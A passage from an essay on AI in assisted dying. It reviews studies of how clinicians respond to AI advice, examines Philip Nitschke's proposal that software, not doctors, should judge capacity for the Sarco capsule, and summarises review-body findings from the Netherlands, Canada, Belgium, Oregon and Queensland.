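Another option is to hide output that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by replacing such output with a message that the program was deferring to the clinician. Accuracy recovered to 55%, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken the missing output to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Similarly, a doctor who sees no untried treatment on the screen could infer that none exists. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose what to hide, which a hospital could not do.

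The most encouraging result came from Liu and Wu (2026), *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, in which 96 Chinese doctors diagnosed ten cases, saw the AI's opinion and could then revise their answers. Reminding doctors of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed raised accuracy from 59% to 72%. Telling them at the start that they bore full responsibility had no effect.

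That second finding is a problem for the middle position, which relies on a named person being responsible. Each group had only 24 doctors, and no patient could come to harm, so doctors facing real liability might be more careful. Still, a law that merely names the doctor as responsible may not make the doctor check. The prompts would also have missed any mistake that doctor and AI shared, as they did most of those in the lung study, because the program moved straight on to the next case when the two agreed.

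### Before or after the doctor's own judgment

Judging a case before seeing the software's output ought to be safer than judging it afterwards, because the doctor then has something to compare the output with. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found that when trainee teachers in China were given misleading advice, those who had recorded a judgment first had nearly twice the odds of a correct final answer.

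Doctors have not shown the same benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, played heart recordings to 48 doctors and final-year medical students while an AI system's accuracy fell steadily from 90% to zero. In the last round, the final answers of participants who judged before seeing the AI's output were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the decline. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw the AI's figure. After seeing it, they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and a wrong one with a correct one in 29.

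In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) showed 70 American doctors an AI's opinion either before or after the doctors formed their own, with no errors planted in the advice. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be chance. Without AI, they scored 75%. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

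Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis were right in only 33 of 104 cases.

The case for making doctors judge before they see the software's forecast is that assisted dying is irreversible. Accuracy alone does not justify the requirement. Suppose a law requires a prognosis of six months or less, and a doctor would give a patient about nine months on her own, but the software forecasts five. If she sees the forecast first, she may write "five to six months" and never know that she would have written nine. If she has already recorded nine, she has to change the record to give a lower figure, and the second doctor can ask why.

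In most of medicine, the mistake would come to light later, when the treatment failed or the patient outlived the forecast. But if a patient has an assisted death in the second month, no one can find out that she would have lived for nine. Even when doctors do see outcomes, they don't always learn from them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed 105 doctors sixty fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as more or less sensitive to a drug. The labels meant nothing, and the doctors learned at once whether each patient had recovered, but they still rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled more sensitive. In assisted dying, the written first judgment may be the only evidence that the software changed anything.

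Under a sensible procedure, the doctor would meet the patient and record a conclusion with reasons before opening the AI's forecast or list of treatments. The software should not receive that conclusion. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers and in 3% when it had not, so much of its apparent agreement probably came from repeating those answers. If the output changes the doctor's conclusion from refusal to approval, she should see the patient again before acting. If it changes the conclusion from approval to refusal, she should give a written reason and the patient should have a way to reach another doctor, because someone wrongly refused may die in the suffering they asked to avoid.

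Patients may also prefer that doctors make an independent assessment before using AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor had done this.

The procedure works for forecasts and suggestions but less well for summaries, because doctors use them to form their judgment. A doctor who relies on a summary has already let the software select what she considers. She could at least talk to the patient before reading it.

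## The case for letting software decide instead of doctors

Philip Nitschke thinks doctors should have no say in whether a person may die, and that software should test the applicant's capacity in their place. The middle position, by contrast, would protect the doctor's judgment from the software.

Nitschke is an Australian former doctor who runs Exit International, which campaigns for assisted dying and advises its members about it. In 1996, under a short-lived law in Australia's Northern Territory, he helped a man with cancer to die, using a machine that the man started himself.

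### A right that doctors should not control

Nitschke argues that because suicide is not a crime, helping with it should not be one either. He told Farrant, in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide*, that he considers ending one's own life a human right, whether or not the person is ill. If he is right, a doctor who turns down a competent adult's request is like a registrar who refuses to marry an eligible couple because he dislikes the match.

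A doctor can tell a patient how her illness will probably go and which treatments remain, but is not trained to judge whether the life she has left is worth living to her. This part of the argument appeals to people who would reject the rest. Canada's law already lets the patient judge her own suffering. Nitschke applies the same reasoning to people who are not ill.

In proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand*, Nitschke also accuses doctors of seeing a wish to die, in anyone who is not terminally ill, as a sign of undiagnosed mental illness. An assessor who reasoned this way would fail every such applicant, because the request itself would count as proof of incapacity. A fair test has to examine how someone reached the decision, not whether the assessor would have made the same one. Nitschke also says assessments are inconsistent, joking to Farrant that a patient who sees three psychiatrists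 "gets four different answers", but showing this would take studies of how often assessors agree.

Nitschke does not fully follow his own principle. He told proto.life that a competent adult's informed, rational decision to die "can never be premature", yet he would require applicants without a serious physical illness to be over fifty. A healthy woman of forty can have capacity, so the age limit must rest on something else, probably the worry that she will change her mind, though people of sixty change their minds too.

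According to Prospect's *My appointment with Dr Death* (2025), a coalition of Australian assisted-dying societies opposed his platforms, and Rodney Syme, the founder of one such group, called his views "aberrant".

### From three questions to an online test

The machine from 1996 included a laptop that displayed three questions to check the patient's competence. Four people died with its help before 1997, when the Australian parliament overturned the law that allowed assisted dying. That law covered only the terminally ill, so a doctor still had to establish that each patient was dying. The three questions were a last check.

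Nitschke's later device, the Sarco, is a capsule in which a person lies down and takes the final step alone. He told Prospect that he invented it for Tony Nicklinson, a paralysed British campaigner who could not use his arms and would have controlled it by voice. Nicklinson died in 2012, long before it was ready. The capsule therefore began as a way for a disabled man to carry out his own decision, and only later became part of a plan to do without doctors.

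By 2021 Nitschke's plan included an AI screening system to establish capacity, according to Euronews' *The Sarco suicide pod aims to take assisted dying out of doctors* (2021). An applicant who passed an online test would receive a code to open the capsule. Some news reports said that Switzerland had approved the device, but Snopes' *Has Switzerland Approved 3D-Printed Pods for Assisted Suicide?* cited a Swiss investigation that found no evidence of government approval. According to Snopes, Swiss rules limit the doctor's role to prescribing the drug and assessing capacity. The capsule needs no prescription, so if software assessed capacity, Nitschke would no longer need a doctor.

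He told proto.life that the test would last an hour or two and follow guidelines suggested by Cameron Stewart, a law professor in Sydney. The applicant would have to understand and remember information about the decision, including its effect on others. She would have to explain her reasons and show that nobody had unduly influenced her. She would also take the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common test of cognitive function. The software would run offline to protect it from hackers, and should give the same result if she took the test again.

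Most of these criteria are close to what doctors must already check by law. The cognitive test is the least useful for this purpose, since a deeply depressed person may still remember a list of words. The new part of the proposal is that no human would have to agree with the result.

### The capsule's first use and the new interview

Nitschke's team had planned an earlier use of the capsule in Switzerland, by a 55-year-old American woman. According to Heise's *Sarco*, they cancelled it after she accused them of disregarding her privacy and wishes, an accusation they deny.

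In September 2024 another American woman, aged 64 and suffering from an immune disease, died in the capsule in a wood in the canton of Schaffhausen. Swissinfo reported that the cantonal authorities had warned they would prosecute anyone involved. The Last Resort, a Swiss organisation, arranged the death, and its leader, Florian Willet, stayed with her. Police seized the capsule and arrested Willet, two people from a law firm that had advised the organisation, and a Dutch newspaper photographer.

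Prosecutors at first suspected an intentional killing, amid an allegation that the woman might have been strangled. Nitschke rejected the allegation, according to ABC News' *Creator of 'suicide capsule' rejects Swiss allegation*, and told Prospect that a film showed her acting without help. On 2 December 2024 prosecutors released Willet and dropped the homicide accusation. They still strongly suspected him of inciting and assisting a suicide, according to The Swiss Times' *Suspect released from custody in Schaffhausen after Sarco operation* (2024). Willet died by assisted suicide in Germany in May 2025.

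The criminal case was still open in the summer of 2026. On 23 June the Swiss Federal Court published two rulings that let prosecutors see material from the law firm's seized computers and phones after a lower court has reviewed the data. TicinoNews' *Capsula Sarco, per il TF è possibile consultare i documenti legali* (2026) explains that the lawyer and his assistant could not rely on professional secrecy because they were suspects.

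AI played no part in this death. Landymore's *Inventor Building AI-Powered Suicide Chamber* reports that Nitschke told the Daily Mail that the AI "wasn't working" at the time and that a Dutch psychiatrist had assessed the woman. An AI assessment would not have prevented the police investigation, because it was about what the helpers had done.

Nitschke says the AI is now finished and will be part of a new capsule in which two people can die together. An animated avatar would interview each applicant online, and the software would then decide whether that person had mental capacity. A pass would switch the capsule on for 24 hours. Anyone who did not use it in that time would have to take the test again.

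There is no public evidence that this software has ever assessed a real applicant for an assisted death, and no published study of how well it works. Nitschke told Farrant that early versions were running but nobody had independently validated them, and that he hoped to use them alongside psychiatric reviews for now. A current language model could easily hold the conversation, but that doesn't show it would reach the right verdict, and a fluent avatar might make people less inclined to ask whether it had.

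He told proto.life that he planned to test the software by comparing its results with those of an experienced psychiatrist. But if psychiatrists are as erratic as he says, agreement with one of them would prove little, and he could blame any disagreement on the psychiatrist. A better study would have several assessors interview each applicant separately, then check whether the software came closer to their shared view than a single assessor usually does.

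### Machines and the doctor's conscience

Tonkens (2015) makes a more careful argument for machines in *Ethics of robotic assisted dying*. Tonkens assumes that physician-assisted suicide is morally permissible, that we build robots to care for patients, and that help with dying is sometimes an important part of caring for the old, and concludes that such a robot may help a terminally ill patient to die at her sound request. The robot would raise no moral problems beyond those that care robots and human assistance already raise. It would also have the advantage of always helping eligible patients, whom a human doctor may be unwilling to help.

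Letting software decide would help where too few doctors are willing to take part. Travelling doctors or a public register of willing ones would also help, but both need enough volunteers.

Machines might also spare clinicians from performing the final act. Nitschke told Prospect that he preferred to let the 1996 machine do it because he "didn't want to be some sort of executioner". His account suggests that the relief was limited. His first patient had invited him to lunch beforehand, and he sat in silence, his shirt soaked in sweat, unable to eat. The machine took over the injection, but he had still helped a man to die. A health service that wanted to spare its staff this experience would have to keep them away from the patient, and then nobody would be there to notice if the patient hesitated.

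Tonkens's conclusion also gives Nitschke less support than it seems to. It concerns patients who are "genuinely eligible", so someone or something must first establish their eligibility. A robot that carries out an approved request replaces the person who would have done so, but the patient still needs an assessor.

Gizmodo's *Controversial Swiss Suicide Pod Gets an AI-Powered Mental Fitness Upgrade* asks why Nitschke needs AI when his team found a psychiatrist for the capsule's only use. The reason, according to Prospect, is that he had to search all over Europe for one. Psychiatrists may refuse because they oppose assisted suicide on principle, because they fear prosecution, or because they have met the applicant and doubt that she has capacity. Software would get round all of these refusals, including the last, which is there to protect her.

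### Who else could decide

Nitschke claims that doctors should not decide who may have an assisted death, and that software should. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, because a country could instead give the decision to a judge or to trained assessors from outside medicine. It could also stop testing whether people are of sound mind and let any adult sign a declaration. Nitschke does not want that, because he believes the right belongs only to people of sound mind. He therefore needs a test, and has to show that software would carry it out better than a judge.

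Nitschke argues that software would be more neutral than psychiatrists, whose results, he told proto.life, depend on their "political and philosophical baggage". Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, replies in Farrant's article that people build and test these systems, usually with past data, and that the systems may entrench existing biases. This is a particular problem for Nitschke, because software that learned from psychiatrists' assessments could reproduce the attitudes he complains about. If it did not learn from them, Exit International, which campaigns for the right to die, would have to choose what counts as a pass, and applicants would depend on the developer's views instead of a psychiatrist's.

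Supporters could answer with a much better proposal, in which a public body would set the standard, test the software and publish the results. James Hughes, a bioethicist quoted by proto.life, thinks that diagnostic software has in general outperformed individual doctors, and the same might be true of judging capacity. But this argument no longer depends on the claim that doctors should not decide. People who want doctors in charge would also have a good reason to use software that judged capacity better than doctors do, and even Nitschke should reject software that judged it worse, because it would deny some competent people what he considers their right.

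Consistency also has a drawback. If one psychiatrist wrongly refuses a woman, she can try another, who may see the mistake. If all clinics used the same program and it misread people with her accent or way of speaking, every clinic would refuse her. She would need a right of appeal to someone or something other than that program.

AI could also inform a person's decision without making it. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at Georgetown University, suggested to proto.life that AI could show someone who wants to die how likely parts of her life are to improve. She could still disagree with the forecast or decide that the improvement would be too small.

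### When one interview is the only check

Whether the choice is voluntary matters as much on Nitschke's view as on anyone else's. If choosing one's death is a right, a woman who asks to die because her family has worn her down has not exercised that right. Stewart's guidelines therefore require her to show that nobody has unduly influenced her. In an online interview, though, the software has little to go on except what she tells it, and a son who is pressuring her could be sitting beside the screen.

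A psychiatrist on a single visit could miss the same pressure. Nitschke says that the traditional assessment is a five-minute talk with a psychiatrist, and that his team did this before the capsule's first use. If that is literally true, an hour with a good AI interviewer might well have been more thorough. But a country can choose a better procedure than a five-minute talk. Under the French law, several professionals consider the case on different days, and each can notice what the others missed, whereas Nitschke's procedure would rely on one conversation.

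The timing makes this worse, because Nitschke's plan sets no minimum wait. The 24-hour limit stops someone from using an assessment that is months old, but a person in acute distress could still pass the test one evening and die before morning. In *“Assisted dying” and the psychiatric reality of death*, Wilson Jones (2026) draws on three decades as a psychiatrist, including years in a hospice. She writes that depression, hopelessness and the sense of being a burden can change dramatically in terminally ill patients even when the physical illness does not. She cites estimates that between 25% and 77% of such patients have major depression, and the width of that range also shows how hard depression is to measure in people who are dying. Depression does not always remove capacity, but it is a good reason to ask again on another day. The deadline may instead push people to act sooner, because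 anyone who wants another week to think has to retake the whole test.

Repeated attempts are a further problem. Suppose the software passes one in twenty people who lack capacity. If each result were independent, someone who took the test ten times would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A more consistent program would allow fewer lucky passes, but applicants could still learn from each failure. Someone else might also sit the test for them. Van Kolfschooten notes that Nitschke has shown interest in using AI to verify the user's identity, which would help with impostors but not with coaching.

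The two-person capsule is the hardest case. A husband of 84 might be dying while his wife of 79 is not. She has always said that she could not live without him, he has arranged everything, and she does not want him to die alone. The avatar interviews them separately, and both understand the facts and give clear reasons. She passes because she has capacity. Somebody, not necessarily a doctor, would have to talk to her without him more than once, and probably to people who know her, to find out whether she would still want to die if he changed his mind.

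## What review bodies have found in existing regimes

The arguments for keeping AI out of assisted dying, using it as a helper or letting it decide all depend on claims about how well people handle assisted dying now. Several countries review assisted deaths and publish the results, so readers can check some of those claims.

### Seven failed cases in the Netherlands

Dutch doctors must report every assisted death, and a committee of a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist then decides whether the doctor met the due care criteria. In 2025 the five regional committees received 10,341 notifications, 3.8% more than in 2024, according to the *Jaarverslag 2025* of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie. These deaths made up 5.97% of all deaths in the Netherlands. Just over half of the patients had cancer.

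The committees found fault in seven cases, or about 0.06% of those they judged (one in 1,600). They judged over 900 more cases than they received because they were clearing a backlog, which included two of the seven, received in 2024.

Five of the seven concerned how the doctor carried out the death. In three of these, the first attempt did not work as intended. Professional guidelines tell doctors to restart the whole procedure when this happens, but the doctors in these cases repeated only part of it and did not properly check that the patient was still deeply unconscious. The committees could not rule out that the women had been aware of what was happening. One of the doctors knew the rule but feared that a fresh attempt would fail too, and wanted to finish for the sake of the woman and her family.

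In the other two cases, a trainee performed part of the act under supervision, although Dutch rules require one doctor to do all of it. One involved a married couple who wanted to die at the same moment. The doctor attended to the husband, and a trainee who had first met the wife that day attended to her.

The sixth case was about the independent doctor, called a consultant, who must see the patient before euthanasia can go ahead. The patient was a woman in her eighties with Alzheimer's disease who still had capacity. Her own doctor brought the consultant to her room because he thought a stranger might frighten her. He had meant to leave after the introduction, but he was professionally interested and stayed with the consultant's permission, keeping silent. When the consultant asked her questions, she looked at her doctor several times as if for help. He realised only later that his presence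 might have influenced her. The committee did not doubt his good intentions, but it held that she had not had an independent assessment.

The seventh concerned a woman in her fifties with complex post-traumatic stress disorder and autism. A psychiatrist had already given a second opinion, and she refused to see another. He had close personal and professional ties to the doctor who would end her life. To protect his independence, the doctor had a colleague ask him for an update and never discussed the patient with him. The committee accepted that he had formed his own view. It still found against the doctor, because a second opinion is supposed to make the doctor test her own conviction, and she could not do that without talking to him.

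No review body found in these cases that a patient did not want to die. The psychiatric case comes closest, since the committee held that the doctor had not met the criteria on voluntariness, suffering and alternatives. But it faulted how she had checked her conclusion and did not find that the conclusion was wrong.

Karremans (2025), in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, a letter to parliament from the junior health minister, reported that psychiatric cases rose from 138 in 2023 to 219 in 2024. They fell to 174 in 2025. Among patients under thirty, the number went from 22 to 30 and then to 19, and the committees found no fault in any of the cases from 2024 or 2025, as Hermans (2026) confirmed in *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*. The committees decline to speculate about the reasons for these changes. Doctors may have become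 more cautious after a public argument about young psychiatric patients, but with numbers this small the fall could also be chance.

Dementia cases, by contrast, rose from 427 to 499. Nearly all of these patients still had capacity. The committees judged eleven cases in which the patient had lost capacity and the doctor relied on an earlier written request.

### Canada's figures and Ontario's committee

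Canadian practitioners reported 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, or 5.1% of all deaths, according to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025). The number of assisted deaths grew by 6.9% that year, down from 36.8% in 2020. Of these 16,499 deaths, 732 were on the second track, which is for people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable.

Assessors found 321 of the 1,233 second-track requests ineligible, about 26%, compared with 3% on the first track. Across both tracks, and including requests not yet assigned to one, another 692 people withdrew and 4,017 died of other causes first. These figures suggest that assessment is more than a formality, but they don't show whether assessors refused the right people.

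The report also states that about three quarters of those who died had received palliative care, though only 23% of those on the second track had. Only 2.5% of all those who died were recorded as having needed it and gone without. But the clinicians who handled the cases supplied these answers, and one who never considered whether a patient with chronic pain might benefit from a palliative team would not record an unmet need.

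Canada has no national review committee, so the closest look at individual cases comes from Ontario. Nurses in Ontario's Office of the Chief Coroner review every reported assisted death, and since January 2024 they have passed selected cases to a committee of sixteen people from law, ethics, medicine, social work and other fields. The office's *Navigating Vulnerability in Non-Reasonably Foreseeable Natural Deaths* (2024), one of the committee's first reports, covers 2023, when 116 of the province's 4,644 assisted deaths were on the second track, for people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable.

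Those 116 people were more isolated than the others. In every age group, they were more likely to live alone, and 73% named a spouse, sibling or child as next of kin, compared with 90% on the first track. They were also more likely to live in the fifth of neighbourhoods with the fewest material resources (28.4%, compared with 21.5% on the first track), a difference of about eight people in a group this size. Nationally, Health Canada found no sign that people who receive assisted dying come disproportionately from poorer areas, but most people in the national figures were on the first track, which could hide a different pattern on the second. Neither analysis measured individual income, and a long illness can make a person poor.

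The committee picks cases that raise difficulties, so nobody can calculate a fault rate from them. The coroner's office says it has concerns about only a small number of deaths. It describes the selected cases as unrepresentative, but says the themes in them are "not uncommon".

Speed is one of those themes. In 2023, 65 people in Ontario died on the day they asked and 154 died the next day, according to The Catholic Herald's *Same-day assisted suicide in Canada, report reveals* (2026), which took the figures from another of the committee's reports. Together, these were nearly 5% of deaths on the first track. Some of these patients could not have waited, but such speed leaves little time to find out whether a request is settled.

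One such case concerned capacity. The Western Standard reported that a man in his seventies with cancer asked for an assisted death five days after entering hospital, then deteriorated rapidly and became delirious. According to the committee, practitioners roused him the next day and took brief responses, such as mouthing "yes", as consent. He may have understood the question, since a delirious person can have lucid moments. But capacity also requires a patient to weigh information, and mouthing a word is very little evidence that he did.

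The law lets some patients avoid this problem. Coelho (2025), a committee member with grave concerns about the Canadian system, describes how people on the first track can sign a waiver that allows the death to go ahead if they lose capacity before the agreed date. The waiver removes the pressure to die early while still able to consent, but it also removes the last chance to refuse in a considered way.

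### What Oregon and Queensland can see

Oregon publishes an annual report but has no committee that judges each case. The state health authority counts the forms that doctors send in and matches them with death certificates. For 2024 it recorded prescriptions for 607 people and 376 deaths. In recent years doctors have referred only about 1% of the patients who died for a psychiatric evaluation. That is surprisingly low given how common depression appears to be among terminally ill people. Doctors may have seen few patients whose judgment was in doubt, or they may not have looked carefully, and nobody can tell which from a count of forms. For most of the deaths, the authority also doesn't know whether there were complications, because no health worker was present.

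The Australian state of Queensland has a review board that checks each completed case for compliance. A 2023 case showed the limits of this review. A woman who had received a lethal substance to use at home died in hospital without taking it, and her elderly partner then took it himself. The law gave him fourteen days to return it. In 2024 a coroner concluded that the law had struck the wrong balance between patients' autonomy and the safe handling of such substances. The woman had been assessed correctly, but no assessor had been asked to consider her partner, and the board had nothing to review yet when he was in danger.

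### A written request from someone who can no longer confirm it

One of the eleven Dutch cases of advanced dementia involved a woman in her sixties, diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease seven years before her death. A year after the diagnosis, she wrote a request for euthanasia and discussed it several times with her family doctor and relatives. By the end she was living on a closed ward, where she cried out and wandered the corridors looking for something she could not find. Neither medication nor anything else the staff tried could comfort her.

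The specialist who treated her there would not perform euthanasia on patients without capacity. A relative turned to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a national centre that takes on requests other doctors decline. One of its doctors visited the patient six times in two months, watched her, read the care notes and spoke to her carers and family. The committee found that the doctor had met all the criteria. The patient was in the situation she had described, she was visibly suffering from it, and nothing she said or did suggested that she no longer wanted to die.

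The specialist and the visiting doctor could have agreed on all these facts and still disagreed about whether a request a woman writes while she has capacity can authorise her death when she no longer understands it. If it cannot, people who fear this kind of decline have to die earlier than they want to, while they can still ask. If the request does remain valid, somebody has to interpret her crying without her being able to correct the interpretation.

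An earlier Dutch case shows how far official bodies can diverge over the same written request. In 2016 a doctor secretly sedated a 74-year-old woman with dementia before euthanasia, and relatives held her when she moved. She had asked in writing to die when she herself thought the time was right. The review committee found the doctor at fault, partly because that wording was unclear. A criminal court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2020 that doctors may act on a written request in advanced dementia.

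### Depression, and a reviewer's own case

Godelieva de Troyer, a Belgian woman, had suffered from depression for about forty years when a doctor ended her life at her request in April 2012. Her son, Tom Mortier, learned of it the next day. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the state had failed to protect her.

In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that Belgium's euthanasia law and the steps taken before the death of the applicant's mother had not violated her right to life. It did find a violation in the review that followed. Her doctor, Wim Distelmans, co-chaired the federal commission that checks such deaths and had not stepped aside when it considered hers. The commission reviewed cases anonymously at first, so a member could recognise his own case and stay silent. The court also found that the criminal investigation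 had taken too long.

The judgment supports those who say that a patient with a psychiatric illness can validly ask to die, and that her doctors could not contact her children against her wishes. It also supports critics, because it shows that for years all of the country's cases had gone through a procedure that did not guarantee an independent check. The commission registered 3,991 deaths in 2024. It needs a two-thirds majority to send a case to prosecutors, and first did so in 2015, thirteen years after the law took effect.

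The court did not have to settle when depression is beyond treatment, and doctors often disagree about that. In one case from the Dutch report, a man had asked his family doctor for euthanasia dozens of times over about seven years. An independent psychiatrist thought the man had capacity but named treatments he had not tried. The first consultant was not convinced that the man's situation was hopeless. His treating psychiatrist then wrote that no realistic options remained. A second consultant, herself a psychiatrist, discussed the untried treatments with the man and concluded that they were no longer reasonable for him. The committee had no doubts about the case.

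Each doubt led the doctor to a more expert opinion, as one would want, so it would be unfair to say that the doctor went on asking until somebody agreed. Still, there were untried treatments, and the psychiatrists knew about them. The remaining judgment was how much more a man who had been ill for over twenty years should have to go through before he could refuse.

### Housing, isolation and a hospice bed

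Ontario's committee discussed Ms B, a woman in her fifties with multiple chemical sensitivity syndrome, a disputed condition in which people report becoming ill from everyday chemicals. She had also been in psychiatric hospital for depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. She spent years looking for a home she could tolerate, and a human rights tribunal awarded money to renovate her flat, but the work did not help enough. One remaining option was to live in a small sealed space. Her isolation contributed greatly to her suffering and to her request for an assisted death.

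The practitioners found her eligible because of her medical condition. Many committee members said they would not have. Some thought she was asking to die because of her housing, and others thought her symptoms were mainly psychiatric. Other members thought her condition did qualify her and that better housing would not have ended her suffering. The committee did not try to reach a consensus.

Part of this dispute is factual, because finding her a suitable home would have shown whether she still wanted to die. Both sides want her to have the home, but they disagree about what should happen if she can't get one. Members who speak for vulnerable people said that assisted dying should not be the answer to failures of policy. Others replied that such failures should not also deprive a person of access to assisted dying, as long as people had made reasonable attempts to get her the services.

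The same report describes Mr A, a man in his forties with inflammatory bowel disease. He depended on his family for housing and money, had declined several kinds of social support, and misused alcohol and opioids. During a psychiatric assessment, the psychiatrist told him about assisted dying. The assessors did not explore his substance use, and nobody offered him treatment for it. His family had concerns, but the file contains no input from them and no reason for leaving them out. The person who carried out the assisted death also drove him to the place where he died.

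The committee was surer in this case that something had been missed. Most members criticised the limited attention to his substance use and thought the practitioners should have done more about his family. Members disagreed again over the drive, which some called a breach of professional boundaries that might have rushed him and others considered kind. They also disagreed about the psychiatrist's suggestion. Some were concerned that a doctor's suggestion carries weight with an isolated man, while some members with psychiatric experience thought that raising the subject can be appropriate when a clinician knows the patient's history.

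A third Ontario case is harder to defend. According to the committee's report, a woman in her eighties with complications after heart surgery told an assessor that she wanted to withdraw her request and have hospice care instead, because of her personal and religious values. Her husband was worn out from looking after her, and the hospice turned her down. He asked for an urgent new assessment, and a second assessor found her eligible. The first assessor was worried about the sudden change and possible pressure, and asked to see her the next day. The others considered the case too urgent to wait. A third assessor approved the request, and she died that evening.

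She may have reasonably decided that she would rather die if she could not have a hospice bed. But the one assessor who had heard her say the opposite wanted to ask her about it, and one more day would have given them time to talk.

### Good compliance or weak detection

The Dutch committees found fault with six cases in 2024, and Karremans told parliament that this generally pointed to a very careful practice. It could instead mean that the committees cannot see most of what goes wrong, and there is evidence for both interpretations.

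The several checks a Dutch case goes through before it reaches a review committee support the view that compliance is good. An independent consultant has met the patient, and doctors know that a bad finding goes to prosecutors and the health inspectorate. Some organisations add their own checks. At Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, medical managers look at every case beforehand and can veto it. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025*, the centre received 5,001 requests in 2025, carried out 1,478 and had no failed cases. Refused requests never reach the review committees, which think refusals may be more common than deaths. If doubtful cases mostly stop early, one would expect a low fault rate.

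Doctors also report things that count against them. In the case of the married couple, the doctor wrote that a trainee had performed the act. The doctor in the psychiatric case disclosed her friendship with the other psychiatrist, and one of the doctors whose cases had complications described them in the report. This speaks well of the doctors, but it is also the best argument that detection is weak. If the doctor beside the woman with Alzheimer's disease had left himself out of the account, and the consultant had done the same, her case would probably have passed review.

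Doctors do not report every case of euthanasia. Dutch surveys of deaths have suggested that they notify roughly four cases in five. In Flanders, Smets and colleagues (2010) estimated in the *BMJ* that doctors had reported only about half of the euthanasia cases in 2007. Doctors had consulted another doctor in 55% of the unreported cases, compared with 98% of the reported ones. They mostly failed to report cases because they did not think of them as euthanasia. The figures are old, and reporting may have improved since, but they show that the cases reviewers see can be handled more carefully than the ones they don't.

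The standard of review also keeps down the number of cases found non-compliant. The Dutch committees check for themselves whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted a colleague and carried out the act properly. For voluntariness, suffering and alternatives, they ask only whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced that the requirement was met. A committee can therefore approve a case in which its members would have refused the request. In 2025 the committees asked doctors for further written explanation in 18 cases and called in a doctor, or occasionally a consultant, in 23.

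Review bodies can also know about a weakness without finding fault. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie noticed in 2025 that consultants regularly failed to speak to patients alone, and that several times the doctor who was to perform euthanasia had been in the room. Only one of those cases failed review. The committees raised the matter with the consultants' organisation, which may well do more good than a string of adverse findings. But the figure of seven alone does not show that the problem was common.

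Canadian reviewers also rely on practitioners' own reports. Practitioners submitted all the data in the *2023 Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Review Team Annual Report* from Ontario's Office of the Chief Coroner, and the office then checked the data for accuracy and completeness. Reviewers who look more closely or count differently find more errors. In *Thousands of errors found in B.C. MAiD cases, internal report shows*, O'Neill (2026) reported on a British Columbia government document that attributed thousands of errors in 2024 to doctors, nurse practitioners and pharmacists. The story comes from the Catholic press, and a total like this can include misdated forms as well as ineligible patients. Comparing it with the seven Dutch failures would not show that Canadian clinicians are hundreds of times more careless.

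Reviewers' independence matters too, as the Mortier case showed. The Evangelical Fellowship of Canada's *Letter to ON Solicitor General on MAiD oversight* (April 2026) objected that Ontario was looking for new committee members "interested in supporting MAiD practice" and had dropped a reference to independent expert review. The group opposes assisted dying and was relying on a newspaper's account, but its concern is reasonable, since the committee has been useful largely because its members disagree.

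Better committees alone cannot fix the timing of review. They meet after the death, when the person who knew most about the request can't answer questions. If a woman's son kept pressuring her until she agreed, her file may still contain the same signatures and calm statements of her wishes as the file of a woman who chose freely.

The low Dutch rate is therefore good evidence that doctors who report their cases follow and document the required steps, but weak evidence that the requests were voluntary or that the patients had capacity. A system that misses most wrongful deaths would publish similar numbers to one that has hardly any, so this gap in the evidence does not prove hidden abuse, though critics sometimes treat it as proof.

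### Types of failure

Different things might have prevented the failures in these records. In the table, a missed fact is something relevant that nobody found out or took into account. A missed step is a precaution that somebody left out or that the procedure failed to ensure. A disagreement about values is one that would remain even if everyone knew the facts and followed the procedure. Some cases involve more than one of these.

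| What went wrong or was disputed | Where | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors did not explore a patient's substance use or hear from his family | Ontario | Missed fact |
| Nobody established why a patient had suddenly changed her mind, or whether her carer's exhaustion had influenced her | Ontario | Missed fact |
| Practitioners accepted brief signs of consent from a delirious patient without showing that he could weigh the decision | Ontario | Missed fact |
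| The patient's own doctor sat in on the independent consultation | Netherlands | Missed step |
| A doctor did not discuss the second opinion with the psychiatrist who gave it | Netherlands | Missed step |
| A trainee performed part of the act, or the doctor did not restart a failed procedure | Netherlands | Missed step |
| A member of the review body did not step aside from his own case | Belgium | Missed step |
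| An unused lethal substance stayed in a home | Queensland | Missed step |
| Doctors did not report a death as euthanasia | Belgium, Netherlands | Missed step |
| Whether a written request still counts once the patient has lost capacity | Netherlands | Disagreement about values |
| How many treatments a psychiatric patient must try | Netherlands | Disagreement about values |
| Whether an unmet need for housing should rule out an assisted death | Ontario | Disagreement about values |
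| Whether a clinician may be the first to mention assisted dying | Ontario | Disagreement about values |

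## Whether AI can judge eligibility

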